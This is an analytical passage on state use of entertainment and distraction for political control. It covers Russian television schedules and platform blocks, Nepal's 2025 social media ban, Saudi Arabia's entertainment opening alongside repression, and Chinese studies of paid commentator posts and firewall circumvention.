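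Between 2012 and 2016 the two channels ran four long campaigns. The first two targeted the punk band Pussy Riot, which had performed in a Moscow cathedral, and Muslim migrants. The others celebrated the annexation of Crimea and the intervention in Syria. Some of the drama was artificial. In April 2013 journalists and politicians were already waiting for a "surprise" inspection of a train from Tajikistan, and the story dominated coverage for a week. The presenter Dmitry Kiselev admitted that his team had "practically staged" another story, about schoolgirls wearing hijabs in southern Russia.

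The main format was the political talk show, where the host could start and stop shouting matches. Tolz and Teper cite research by the political scientist Matthew Baum, who found that people soon forget the facts in such programmes but remember how a story made them feel.

Agitainment therefore differs from crowding out, because it lets a government amuse people without losing their attention for its propaganda.

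The schedules changed more slowly than Tolz and Teper's account suggests. Poluekhtova and Ovchinskaya (2023), in *Телевидение в периоды общественных кризисов*, a study of television in times of crisis, classified everything the three channels broadcast from 2012 to 2022. Political programmes took up 7% of airtime each year from 2013 to 2015 and reached 18% only in 2019, so the early campaigns must have relied heavily on longer news bulletins and documentaries. The added political talk shows replaced films and drama series, while light entertainment shows also grew slightly, from 28% of airtime in 2015 to 31% in 2019.

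### The schedule after the invasion

Immediately after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Channel One filled its weekdays with news and political talk shows. Poluekhtova and Ovchinskaya found that it dropped almost all its entertainment talk shows and, for a while, its evening drama series. News bulletins went from every three hours to every hour, according to The Moscow Times (2022). The Warsaw research centre OSW noted in *Weapons of mass deception* (2022) that a single episode of a political show on the Rossiya channels could last up to three hours.

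Compared with 2021, airtime for political programmes rose by 81% on one of the two main channels and by 146% on the other, but fell by 2% on NTV. Entertainment, including films, series and sport, still made up 51% of airtime across all three channels in 2022, the first year of the war, down from 68% in 2012. News and politics rose from 23% to 42% over the same period.

Some shows may have been cancelled because of the people in them. Davydov, in *How the war changed Russia's media consumption*, notes that the cuts reduced the television appearances of creative professionals, many of whom were critical of the war. Ivan Urgant's popular late-night show was among those cancelled.

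Entertainment began to return within the year. Rossiya 1 relaunched Andrei Malakhov's talk show at the end of September 2022, and by the end of the year Channel One had brought back its evening series, some of its entertainment talk shows and a celebrity skating contest.

### What viewers watched

The average Russian watched 230 minutes of television a day in 2022, more than the year before, and 220 minutes in the first half of 2023. Vartanova and colleagues attribute the rise to interest in the news. But viewers soon moved back towards lighter programmes:

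| Share of viewing time, all channels | 2022 | First half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Drama series | 26% | 28% |
| Entertainment and music | 16% | 18% |
| Social and political programmes | 14% | 12% |
| News | 14% | 13% |

People who watched political talk shows also spent less time on them, 16 minutes a day instead of 20.

The three main channels' share of the television audience fell from 35.5% in the first full week of the war to 31.6% in mid-September, then rose the following week, when Putin announced a partial mobilisation. *Russians tired of propagandists*, a Ukrainian News article, cites the research firm Romir for a much steeper decline of a quarter in the channels' reach between February and August. Reach can fall faster than share because a channel can keep most of its share of a smaller summer audience. The article also says that entertainment shows replaced the leading political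 talk shows in the top ten late in 2022. A Ukrainian outlet has an interest in showing that Russian propaganda is failing, but Russian industry figures also show a move towards entertainment.

Viewers tired of the war could watch something else. Viewing time on Russian streaming services rose by 60% in 2022, even though Netflix had left and the Hollywood studios had stopped supplying new films. NTV, which invested more in entertainment premieres that autumn, overtook Channel One in the annual ratings, though its news audience also grew.

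### Mobilising people and keeping them uninvolved

A government at war needs some people to enlist and many more to accept the hardship, but it doesn't want the whole population to become politically active. Political talk shows can win support for the war, but they also keep reminding people of it. Entertainment lets people forget the war, but it also lets them forget the reasons they are supposed to support it.

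According to Poluekhtova and Ovchinskaya, Rossiya 1 showed politics almost non-stop on weekdays, which drew a mostly male audience. On weekends it showed melodramas for women and music shows for everyone.

The channels had responded very differently to the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 they showed 9% more entertainment programmes and 8% more drama series, and Rossiya 1 cut its political shows by 29%. At the time, the government needed people to stay at home and had no enemy to rally them against. The different response in 2022 suggests that Russian officials and broadcasters did not see amusement as the best way to keep people quiet in every crisis.

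Political television can also make people withdraw from politics. Denis Volkov, director of the Levada Center, a polling organisation, said that Russians were avoiding war news to protect their mental and physical health. In that case, the demand for entertainment followed fatigue with politics.

An analysis of television propaganda from 2022 to 2025, published by the academic network PONARS Eurasia, found that the channels adjusted their pre-war model instead of overhauling it. It concluded that this helped to make the war seem normal and keep the government's core audience. The adjustment is visible in the broadcasts, but its effect on viewers is harder to establish because every region received the same channels and critics of the war risked prison.

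### State money for patriotic entertainment

The government also pays for entertainment that promotes official values. Its main channel for such content online is the Institute for Internet Development, which funds films, series, games and videos. Vartanova and colleagues put the institute's spending for 2022–2024 at 45 billion roubles (roughly $500 million), part of which was still planned when they wrote. The money went to 935 projects, and video took 65% of it. The institute supported 26% of the original films and series that Russian streaming services released in 2022.

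These figures measure how much the state supplied, not how many people watched or whether it changed their views. The audience evidence is mixed. *The Witness*, a 2023 feature film about the invasion, cost the state about 200 million roubles and earned less than 14 million in its first two weeks in cinemas. The institute spent about 490 million roubles on *Smuta*, a game set in seventeenth-century Russia that received poor reviews when it came out in 2024. But older patriotic themes still attract large audiences. Seven of the twenty most-watched broadcasts in the first half of 2023 were part of the 9 May celebrations of victory in the Second World War.

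### Slowing YouTube and blocking other platforms

On an average day in 2022, television reached 84% of Russians aged 55 and over but only 49% of those aged 18 to 34. Many younger people used foreign platforms, and YouTube had the largest monthly audience of any social media site in the country.

Russia started to slow YouTube noticeably in the summer of 2024. The telecoms company Rostelecom first blamed Google for failing to maintain its equipment in Russia. A senior member of parliament then said that the slowdown was deliberate, a response to YouTube's removal of Russian channels and its refusal to follow Russian law. In November 2026 videos still did not load normally, according to SecurityLab's *Какие популярные сайты, социальные сети и сервисы заблокированы в России* (2026), a list of restricted services. These are some of the others:

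| Service | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, X | Blocked in 2022 |
| Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers | Blocked in October 2024 |
| Snapchat | Blocked in 2025 |
| Roblox, a children's gaming platform | Blocked from December 2025 to June 2026 |
| WhatsApp | Calls restricted in August 2025; block confirmed in February 2026 |
| Telegram | Calls restricted in August 2025; wider restrictions and partial blocking later |

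Russia's official reasons for blocking platforms vary. A court declared Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, an extremist organisation. Radio Svoboda reported that the official reason for blocking Roblox was "LGBT" content.

The main political advantage of blocking, which is not among these reasons, is that it cuts off independent news and private conversation along with the comedy on the same platforms. Russia's regulator has demanded that YouTube, TikTok and Telegram block Dozhd, an independent television channel, under the country's "foreign agents" law, according to Radio Svoboda. If a platform refuses, the government can remove the journalism only by blocking the whole platform, including its entertainment. In *Wielki rosyjski firewall* (2025), OSW calls the wider campaign an attempt at a final reckoning with the free internet. The government seems to fear independent news and people's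 ability to organise more than it values any calming effect of foreign entertainment. It also promotes domestic substitutes, such as VK Video and Rutube.

Many people got around the blocks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Davydov reports that the number of active Russian-speaking Instagram users fell by 48% in the six weeks after the invasion, so about half remained. In one poll, 38% saw nothing wrong with using blocked social networks, and 18% found it unacceptable.

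Public protest has been rare and small. In December 2025, several dozen people protested against the Roblox ban in the Siberian city of Tomsk. The platform returned on 10 June 2026, when Москва 24 reported that it was working without restrictions for the first time in six months. AndroidInsider's *Роскомнадзор сдался* ("Roskomnadzor has surrendered", 2026) reports the digital ministry's explanation that the company had complied in full. Despite the headline, there is no clear evidence that complaints from players or parents changed the decision by Roskomnadzor, the regulator.

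### Nepal, September 2025

A ban on social platforms had a different outcome in Nepal. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and Discord, because the companies had not registered with the authorities. TikTok had registered and stayed online. On 8 September thousands of young people demonstrated in the capital, Kathmandu, and in other cities, and 19 people died when police opened fire. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds set fire to parliament and other public buildings, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

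This sequence suggests that the ban set off the protests but cannot by itself explain the fall of the government. The unrest grew even though people could use the platforms again on 9 September, and the most obvious reason is the killings of the day before. Many Nepalis had also long been angry about corruption and a lack of jobs, which drives large numbers of young people to work abroad. In the weeks before the ban, they had shared videos contrasting the luxurious lives of politicians' children, the "nepo kids", with their own.

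The ban also took away more than entertainment. Families used WhatsApp and Facebook to speak to relatives working abroad, and activists used social media to expose corruption. People may have protested because they had lost their amusements, their contact with their families or their means of criticising the government, and the events are not enough to tell these motives apart.

The gathering effect also appeared in Nepal. After Oli resigned, thousands of young people debated the country's future on Discord, a platform built for gamers, and voted there for a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, as interim leader. Karki took office on 12 September, after talks with the president and the army.

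Russia restricted platforms over several years, never all at once, which gave users time to find VPNs or substitutes. This may have reduced the risk of a similar reaction, but Russia also had a far more repressive police force and had already jailed or driven abroad most of the people who could have led one.

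## The opening of entertainment in Saudi Arabia

Until 2016 the Saudi state controlled entertainment mainly by forbidding it. The kingdom had no public cinemas and almost no public concerts, and religious police kept unrelated men and women apart. The government has since become the country's main promoter of public entertainment, while treating its critics more harshly.

### From closed cinemas to Riyadh Season

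In April 2016 Mohammed bin Salman, who became crown prince the next year, launched Vision 2030, a plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. The government also created the General Entertainment Authority to license and sponsor events. Concerts, a Comic-Con and a mixed-gender National Day celebration followed. At the celebration, people danced in the streets to electronic music, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Government to invest $64 bn in entertainment in next decade*.

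By early 2018, the government had lifted a 35-year ban on cinemas and let women into football stadiums, as ArtsJournal (2018) reported. The authority's head announced a plan for the state and private companies to invest $64 billion in entertainment over ten years. The authority's actual spending is harder to establish.

Attendance figures are easier to find, though they come from the government. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia’s entertainment sector attracts 76 million visitors in 2024* (2025) credits more than 19 million visitors to Riyadh Season alone, an annual festival of concerts, shows and sport that began in 2019. For 2025 the authority reported over 89 million visitors to all entertainment, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts over 89m visitors in its entertainment sector in 2025* (2026). Saudi Arabia has only about 35 million inhabitants, so this must be a count of visits, and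 it works out at roughly

89 ÷ 35 ≈ 2.5

visits per inhabitant, even if no foreign tourists are included. As in Augustan Rome, attendance at events takes too little time to crowd out politics, though television, phones and games fill many more hours.

The state has also invested heavily in sport and games, mostly through its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which the crown prince chairs. The fund financed the LIV golf tour, took control of four leading Saudi football clubs in 2023, and bought the mobile games company Scopely through a subsidiary the same year. Riyadh held the first Esports World Cup in 2024. The 2034 football World Cup will bring foreign journalists to Saudi Arabia. When Argentina hosted the tournament in 1978, the expected arrival of the foreign press led the government to abduct its opponents before the tournament began.

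### Arrests, sentences and executions

In September 2017 the authorities arrested dozens of clerics, writers and academics, among them the popular preacher Salman al-Awda. In May 2018, weeks before the ban on women driving ended, the authorities began arresting women who had campaigned against it. That October, Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul.

Courts have also imposed extreme sentences for online posts. In 2022 an appeal court gave Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, 34 years in prison for tweets supporting activists. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with very few followers, to death for posts and videos. In 2024 judges replaced the death sentence with 30 years in prison. The political scientist Guido Steinberg concludes in *A Fourth Saudi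 State* (2026) that authoritarianism under the crown prince is far more radical than it was before 2015.

Executions also increased. The figures below combine official attendance totals with execution counts from ADHRB's *Executions in Saudi Arabia* (2026), Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) and ALQST's *Execution of yet another Saudi child offender heightens fears for others* (2026). The attendance figure for early 2026 comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *45.7 Million Visitors Boost Saudi Arabia's Entertainment Sector*.

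| Year | Entertainment visits | Executions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 76.9 million | 338–345 |
| 2025 | Over 89 million | At least 356, a record |
| 2026 | 45.7 million, January–June | 187 by 20 October |

The number of executions is a poor measure of political repression. Of the 187 people executed by 20 October 2026, 114 had been convicted of drug offences and 15 of terrorism. The 2026 total is also likely to be lower than the 2025 total, since the same pace would give about 233 for the full year.

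Some of the executions were connected to protest. On 17 October 2026, four days before the seventh Riyadh Season was due to open, the government executed five men from the Eastern Province, where many of the country's Shia minority live. The interior ministry said that they had joined a foreign terrorist organisation and fired at security personnel. ALQST, a Saudi human rights group, says that one of them, Hassan Zaki al-Faraj, had taken part in protests against discrimination, that interrogators tortured him, and that at least one of his alleged offences dated from his childhood.

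### Why repression and entertainment grew together

The clergy had long opposed cinemas, concerts and mixed audiences. The royal family tolerated their opposition because its alliance with religious scholars, which dated from the 1740s, gave it legitimacy. From 2017 the crown prince curbed the scholars' influence and promoted Saudi nationalism instead. Jailing clerics therefore removed possible critics and made it easier to hold concerts.

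Entertainment could in turn weaken the religious movements. In AGSIW's *Let Me Entertain You*, written in early 2018, the political scientist Kristin Smith Diwan explains that young Saudis had few ways to meet outside the after-school activities and summer camps that Islamist networks dominated. New clubs, concerts and sports gave them an alternative. Diwan describes this as an incentive that complemented repression, since the government was also imprisoning the networks' leaders.

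The government was also asking more of its citizens. Saudis had long accepted little say in politics in return for public jobs, subsidies and low taxes, and Chatham House (2017) expected the new economic policies to change that bargain. The government introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15% in 2020. Such measures can cause resentment, which gives a ruler reason both to please the public and to frighten anyone who might organise opposition.

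Entertainment and repression also act on different people. A concert may make a mildly dissatisfied accountant less inclined to complain, but it is unlikely to change the mind of a committed activist. The government can silence activists by imprisoning them, but it can't imprison millions of mildly dissatisfied people. If a protest needs both organisers and many willing followers, repression makes one less likely by removing organisers, and entertainment does so by reducing the number of people willing to follow them.

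The state also took over entertainment that young people had organised for themselves. During research in the kingdom between 2011 and 2015, Diwan found hiking groups, reading circles, underground theatre and successful comedy collectives on YouTube. Thousands of people tried to attend one series of talks in Riyadh. Religious movements often targeted the organisers, and the interior ministry interrogated them.

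Such groups could have brought people together. Today the entertainment authority decides who may hold a public event. It issued 6,490 licences in 2025, and there were 92,025 inspections. Much of this is probably ordinary safety and consumer regulation, but the licensing system also makes it hard to draw a crowd without the government's permission.

The authority also controls what performers say. The terms for the 2025 Riyadh Comedy Festival barred jokes criticising Saudi Arabia, the royal family or any religion, according to *The Riyadh Comedy Festival Isn't Trying to Change Your Opinion* (Leber, 2025). The organisers also withdrew invitations from comedians who had joked that they cared little whether the kingdom had killed a reporter.

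Saudi Arabia is a clear counterexample to the idea that rulers who turn to entertainment give up force. Its government uses too much open repression to count as a case of soft control. Entertainment could still have replaced some repression, since the government might have arrested even more people if it had kept the cinemas closed. This can't be tested, and the government's record gives little reason to assume it.

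### Other reasons for the opening

The crown prince has come unusually close to stating a political motive. In a 2016 interview recounted by Leber, he said that "good recreational and cultural opportunities" could make up for lower incomes. But *Future of arts & entertainment brings hope to Saudi youth* (Damanhouri, 2016) presents a less political version of his argument, in which Saudis had good incomes but lived less well than they could because there was so little to do. A government that wanted only to improve its citizens' lives could also have made that argument.

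The economic case for the opening is also strong. Saudis spend 80% of their entertainment money abroad, according to Invest Saudi's *Culture and Entertainment*, an official page for investors. Vision 2030 set a target of raising household spending on culture and entertainment from 2.9% to 6%, which would create jobs at home if the money stayed in the country. In 2025 domestic tourists spent 127.1 billion riyals (about $34 billion), 10% more than the year before, according to OECD figures in Arriyadiyah's *(OECD): 3 ملايين سائح أجنبي زاروا السعودية عام 2025* (2026). Much of that was not spent on entertainment, and some would have been spent without the new policy, but the domestic market is clearly large.

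Economic motives don't fully explain the kingdom's spending on entertainment. The entertainment authority pays foreign stars more than the market rate, and even the kingdom's Advisory Council, which has little power, has questioned its spending and poor record-keeping. Leber thinks personal taste matters too. The authority's head, Turki Al-Sheikh, is an old friend and gaming companion of the crown prince and has spent heavily on boxing, while the governor of the Public Investment Fund (PIF) has steered the fund towards golf, his passion.

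Human rights groups often call the sports investments "sportswashing", an attempt to distract foreigners from abuses. Leber finds this explanation unconvincing for the comedy festival, which drew far more foreign attention to Saudi censorship than the execution of a Saudi journalist had a few months earlier. But a failed attempt to improve the country's image would also have drawn such attention, so the backlash is only weak evidence about the organisers' intentions.

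The gains in personal freedom are real, whatever the government's motive. Women can now drive to a concert, sit in a mixed audience and watch a football match in a stadium, which most Saudi women could not do before. A woman who thinks better of the government because she can drive is judging a policy that changed her life, not being distracted from politics.

### What young Saudis think

The gratitude effect is more plausible in Saudi Arabia than in most of the earlier cases, because one man has publicly claimed credit for the opening. Arresting the women who had campaigned to drive made it harder to credit activists instead. Roman emperors similarly tried to keep the public's gratitude for themselves. La Boétie complained that emperors won applause by returning what they had taken, and the Saudi case is similar because the state had itself enforced the bans it lifted.

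In *Saudi Arabia*, Dazi-Héni (2021) writes that the crown prince, who had little support in the royal family beyond his father, used urban young people's excitement about reform to consolidate his power. Steinberg agrees that the prince relies on the young, but thinks their continued support will depend mainly on whether the economy can provide for them without oil. Youth unemployment remains high. If Steinberg is right, any goodwill won through entertainment won't last long without jobs.

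Surveys can't settle the matter, because people may hide their opinions. Suppose that 60% of Saudis support the government and half of the others pretend to. A survey will then report

60% + (½ × 40%) = 80%.

If longer prison sentences frighten three-quarters of the others into pretending, it will report

60% + (¾ × 40%) = 90%.

Approval appears to have risen by ten points, although nobody has changed their mind. Concerts and long prison sentences for online posts arrived in the same years, so either could explain a rise in reported approval.

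The entertainment authority reports a 95% satisfaction index from more than 755,000 survey responses, but the index measures satisfaction with the events, not with the government. Cleveland's *Saudi Public Opinion in a Changing Middle East* reports growing support for moderate interpretations of Islam. That is consistent with a real change in attitudes, but the government also now wants people to express such support.

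Kubenic (2026), in *How are Saudis viewing the US‑Iran war?*, describes a "near-total vacuum" of independent polling in the kingdom. In his own online survey, which received a little over 300 responses, 49% supported Saudi strikes on Iranian missile sites and 51% opposed them. Evidently some Saudis will disagree about a sensitive policy in a survey, but a question about the crown prince personally is much more dangerous to answer.

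Comparisons between groups are more useful than overall approval, as long as fear distorts each group's answers about equally. *How immigration policies sustain authoritarian regimes in Saudi Arabia* (Matsuo and Hamanaka, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which support for the crown prince was lowest among traditional kinship-based groups. It attributes much of his support among other groups to an immigration system that favours citizens over migrant workers. Traditional groups may also like the new entertainment least, though the survey did not test this. Diwan notes that some early events met resistance outside the major cities.

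A comparison like the Italian one, between towns that got cinemas and festivals early and those that got them later, would be better evidence. But Saudi Arabia holds no national elections, so researchers would again have to rely on what people dare to say.

### The purchase of Electronic Arts

On 4 August 2026 the PIF and two American investment firms completed their purchase of Electronic Arts (EA), the Californian publisher of *EA Sports FC*, *The Sims* and *Battlefield*. According to Electronic Arts' *EA Announces Completion of Acquisition by PIF, Silver Lake, and Affinity Partners* (2026), shareholders had approved the sale in December 2025 and received $210 a share. The deal, worth about $55 billion, was the largest private-equity buyout ever.

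The PIF owns 93.4% of EA, according to mobilegamer.biz's *EA’s $55bn sale to Saudi-led consortium is officially complete*, compared with 5.5% for Silver Lake and 1.1% for Affinity Partners, the firm run by Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law. EA has left the stock exchange, so outsiders will probably learn less about its finances and decisions.

This kind of control lets an owner replace managers, set budgets, close studios and decide which games to make. It could also lead developers to avoid subjects that might offend the Saudi government, even if nobody orders them to. Players would find such self-censorship hard to detect because they rarely know which ideas a studio has rejected.

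Opponents of the sale worry most about data. AP's *Video game giant Electronic Arts closes $55 billion go-private sale* (2026) quotes the campaign #BlockTheEADeal, which warned that the buyers had gained "access to 700 million players worldwide" and that a foreign state could misuse their data. The fund must still follow privacy law in the countries where those people play, and owning EA does not give Saudi officials a legal right to players' messages. But state ownership makes an informal request for data harder to refuse, and laws against misuse work only if someone can discover it.

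The $20 billion of debt that partly financed the deal also limits what the fund can do with EA. The debt is more than two and a half times EA's annual revenue of about $7.5 billion. It has to be repaid from players' spending, and obvious propaganda could drive those players away. The fund also has a commercial reason to own EA, since games are a large industry that it had already invested in.

The purchase gives the Saudi government little new power to pacify its own citizens, who could already play EA's games. It matters more for people abroad, because a foreign government now controls games where they spend time and talk to one another. Four months after the sale, the main objections still concern what the fund could do with that control, and there is no public evidence that it has used EA for political ends.

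## Online distraction in China

Fear distorts most of the evidence about Saudi opinion. People in China also have reason to be careful about what they tell interviewers, but researchers there have used a leaked archive of government emails, a randomised experiment and the overnight blocking of a popular app. These sources let them separately examine timed distraction, crowding out and the claim that entertainment makes people easier to persuade.

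### The leaked emails from Zhanggong

Many people in China believe that the government pays commentators, known as the "50 cent party", to pose as ordinary citizens online. The name comes from a rumoured fee of half a yuan (about eight US cents) per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found that these commentators hardly ever argue with the government's critics, though most journalists and scholars had assumed that they did.

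The evidence came from Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the southeastern province of Jiangxi. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the district's Internet Propaganda Office. Commentators had sent the office copies of their posts as proof of their work, and King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from 1,208 of these emails. Government bodies, including the tax bureau and the district court, produced 99.3% of the posts. There was no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents or any other fee per post, so officials probably wrote them as part of their jobs.

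The researchers read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that taunted foreign countries or argued with anyone. If 5% of all the posts had done so, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been about 1 in 30,000 (0.95²⁰⁰). They used text-analysis software on the full set and estimated that 80% of the posts were what they call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and thanks to revolutionary heroes. One post reads simply "I love China". Another 14% offered praise or suggestions on uncontroversial subjects such as better housing.

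The posts were a distraction but hardly entertainment, since few people read about revolutionary martyrs for pleasure. The escape effect is therefore unlikely to explain anything the posts achieved, and if they worked, they did so by changing the subject.

### What the bursts show

The posts came in bursts. In the summer of 2013, riots broke out in Shanshan, a county in the western region of Xinjiang. At 5:30 that afternoon, the Zhanggong office sent an email pointing to three popular posts about the violence. By 8 p.m. it had reported to the city government that its commentators had written hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. In May 2014, a burst of 3,500 posts on various topics followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital.

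The response to Shanshan is the clearest example of timed distraction so far, because officials changed the subject within hours of a particular event. But the two bursts that followed violence contained only about 4,600 posts, or 11% of the archive. More than 18,000 posts, or 41%, appeared around the Qingming festival in April 2013, when families visit their relatives' graves. Most of the other bursts coincided with party meetings, anniversaries and propaganda campaigns.

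King and colleagues argue that officials also fear protest at such times. Qingming, for example, draws attention to the people killed in the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. This is plausible, but a propaganda office would probably praise martyrs on a day for the dead even if it expected no trouble. The researchers doubt that the posts were ordinary propaganda because, they argue, the party's propaganda departments have traditionally tried to shape opinion, not to post cheerful irrelevancies. The emails do include an instruction to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events", but it supports the researchers' explanation of the posts after the riots and the explosion better than their explanation of the holiday posts.

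### From one district to 448 million posts

To find out whether Zhanggong was typical, King and colleagues needed a way to recognise commentators without leaked emails. The archive named 498 active accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Of these, 202 had commented on or forwarded posts from the district government and had ten followers or fewer. The researchers then looked for accounts with both features elsewhere in Zhanggong and in 100 randomly chosen counties. The table leaves out personal and commercial posts.

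| Source of posts | Cheerleading | Factual reporting | Praise or suggestions | Argument or taunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked emails | 80% | Little | 14% | Almost none |
| Weibo accounts named in the emails | 51% | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| Similar accounts in Zhanggong | 57% | 16% | 22% | 4% |
| Similar accounts in 100 counties | 64% | 18% | 9% | 8% |

Cheerleading is less dominant outside the emails, perhaps because commentators sent the office their most enthusiastic work. Argument is rare everywhere.

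The national estimate starts with the 30,215 posts that the archive contains for a single year. The researchers found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong with the two features, including the 202 in the archive. If the others were equally active, the district produced

30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 ≈ 154,000 posts,

or 0.531 for each of its roughly 290,000 internet users. Applying that rate to Jiangxi gave 10.65 million posts, and scaling up from Jiangxi to China's 618 million internet users gave 448 million posts a year.

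The last two steps do not quite match. The total for Jiangxi assumes about 20 million internet users in the province, but the researchers then divided that total by 14.68 million users to get the rate for the whole country. Applying Zhanggong's rate directly gives

0.531 × 618 million ≈ 328 million.

The other assumptions matter even more. Zhanggong has less than 0.05% of China's internet users. Without the adjustment for accounts missing from the archive, the estimate would fall from 448 million to 88 million. King and colleagues do not give a margin of error, but they set out their assumptions so that others can change them. Their figure is good evidence that the programme was very large, but not of its exact size.

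Even 448 million posts would be a small part of the Chinese internet. The researchers estimate that about 212 million of them appeared on commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year, or roughly 1 post in 380. Their published ratio of 1 in 178 fits all 448 million posts, including those on government sites. At that density, commentators could change the subject only by posting many messages at once or by concentrating on particular pages. People wrote all the posts by hand, work that language models could now greatly reduce.

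### The survey and the state newspaper

King and colleagues also asked suspected commentators directly. Posing as ordinary users, members of the team sent private messages that complimented people on their posts and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for such work. Among suspected commentators who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commentators from the leaked emails and 19% of other Weibo users. If only half of the suspects had been real commentators, the expected share would have been

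(½ × 57%) + (½ × 19%) = 38%.

The answers therefore suggest that most of the suspects were real. But only 6.5% of the people contacted replied, and 19% of ordinary users also said yes, so some people must have said yes for other reasons.

After an early draft of the research reached the press, the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the party's *People's Daily*, responded with a Chinese-language editorial that defended opinion guidance as necessary and said Chinese society generally agreed. Its only objection to the research was a hint that the researchers had confused official commentators with unofficial ones. King and colleagues treat the editorial as tacit confirmation of their results. That is reasonable for the programme's existence, but the newspaper's failure to dispute the figure of 448 million does little to confirm it. The researchers also checked the claim about public agreement.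 Among comments that expressed an opinion, 82% on the newspaper's site supported opinion guidance, but only 30% on Weibo did.

Nobody has shown how well the posts distracted people, as King and colleagues acknowledge. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found that people who follow a crisis closely can also come across unrelated sensitive political information. This suggests that distraction may be least effective in a serious crisis, when a government most needs it.

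### What students did with an open internet

A government has less need to distract people from forbidden news if they don't want to read it. In the Beijing experiment by Chen and Yang, students with free access to the uncensored internet showed little interest in foreign news.

The tool for bypassing censorship took less than a minute to set up and normally cost $25 a month. To disguise the purpose of the study, Chen and Yang also gave 100 randomly chosen students a subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service similar to Netflix. Within a week, 86% of them had activated it. Of the students who received the tool for bypassing censorship without encouragement, only 55% ever activated it.

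Students who used the tool regularly but received no encouragement spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including 41 minutes on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of these students read foreign news regularly. Fear is unlikely to explain this, because most participants used the tool to look at pornography at least once, even though they knew that it logged their browsing. Trust in the government does not explain the lack of interest either. About 69% of students said they did not completely trust the central government, and the estimate was almost the same when the survey hid individual answers.

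For two months, students received newsletters that encouraged them to read foreign news by describing foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media. The newsletters had almost no effect. Over the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quiz questions by finding the answers on the front page of the Chinese-language *New York Times*. Reading time on the site rose to 5.6 minutes a week among those who had activated the tool.

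After the quizzes ended, students who had received encouragement still read the site for 3.4 more minutes a week than those who had received only access. They read most when there was major news, and in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, their reading time was 157% above average. The newsletters had already told students where to look, but students started reading only when someone paid them a little to do so. Yang nevertheless concluded in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that people need to know where to look.

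The students who read more also became more inclined to leave China. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, they were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, and their trust in the government was 21.3% lower. Since they were no more likely to plan a protest, emigration may have been how they acted on what they had learned. News also spread slowly. When a student who actively read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In Chen and Yang's simulations, giving many more students free access would not inform the student population as a whole, but combining access with encouragement would.

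This is a weaker form of control than the one Huxley imagined. In Beijing, the chance to earn $10 in quizzes gave participants a lasting interest in politics, which it would not have done for Huxley's citizens, who are conditioned from birth. The Chinese government benefits from people's low interest in blocked news, but it cannot depend on that alone, as the effect of the quizzes shows.

The popularity of the Youku subscriptions is consistent with crowding out but does not prove it, because students may have preferred a familiar service to an unfamiliar tool. The 100 subscriptions are also too few to show a modest effect on political attitudes.

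### The Instagram block

China blocks many foreign websites through a system known as the Great Firewall. The government left Instagram open until 29 September 2014, when it blocked the app days after mass protests began in Hong Kong, reportedly to keep pictures of the protests from reaching the mainland. In a 2018 study, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used location-tagged posts to see what people did after the block.

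About 53% of the daily Instagram users in the study's sample kept using it after the block, through a VPN. VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China in a day. VPNs also gave access to other banned sites, and new Twitter accounts on the mainland jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. According to an interview about the study published by the Open Technology Fund, views of Chinese-language Wikipedia's articles on Tiananmen Square and the party's leaders suddenly rose sharply. People who joined Twitter after the block began to discuss the Hong Kong protests about a day later.

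Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It does not require anger at censorship or any interest in politics. Almost 80% of the first accounts that the new Twitter users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. The users installed the software to keep an amusement they already had, and it also gave them easy access to political pages.

The block is a more likely cause of the new Twitter accounts than the protests in Hong Kong. The number of new users rose on the day of the block, not when the protests began three days earlier, and Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump. The protests did, however, give people something to read about when they arrived.

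The result seems to contradict the Beijing experiment, in which students with free access ignored foreign news. The difference may be one of scale. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people got around the Great Firewall to stay on Instagram. If only 5% of 8 million looked at political pages, that would still be

5% × 8 million = 400,000 people.

The long-term effect was similar. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the Twitter users who discussed his death included about three times as many people who had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold, so these newcomers were on average less likely than other users to discuss him.

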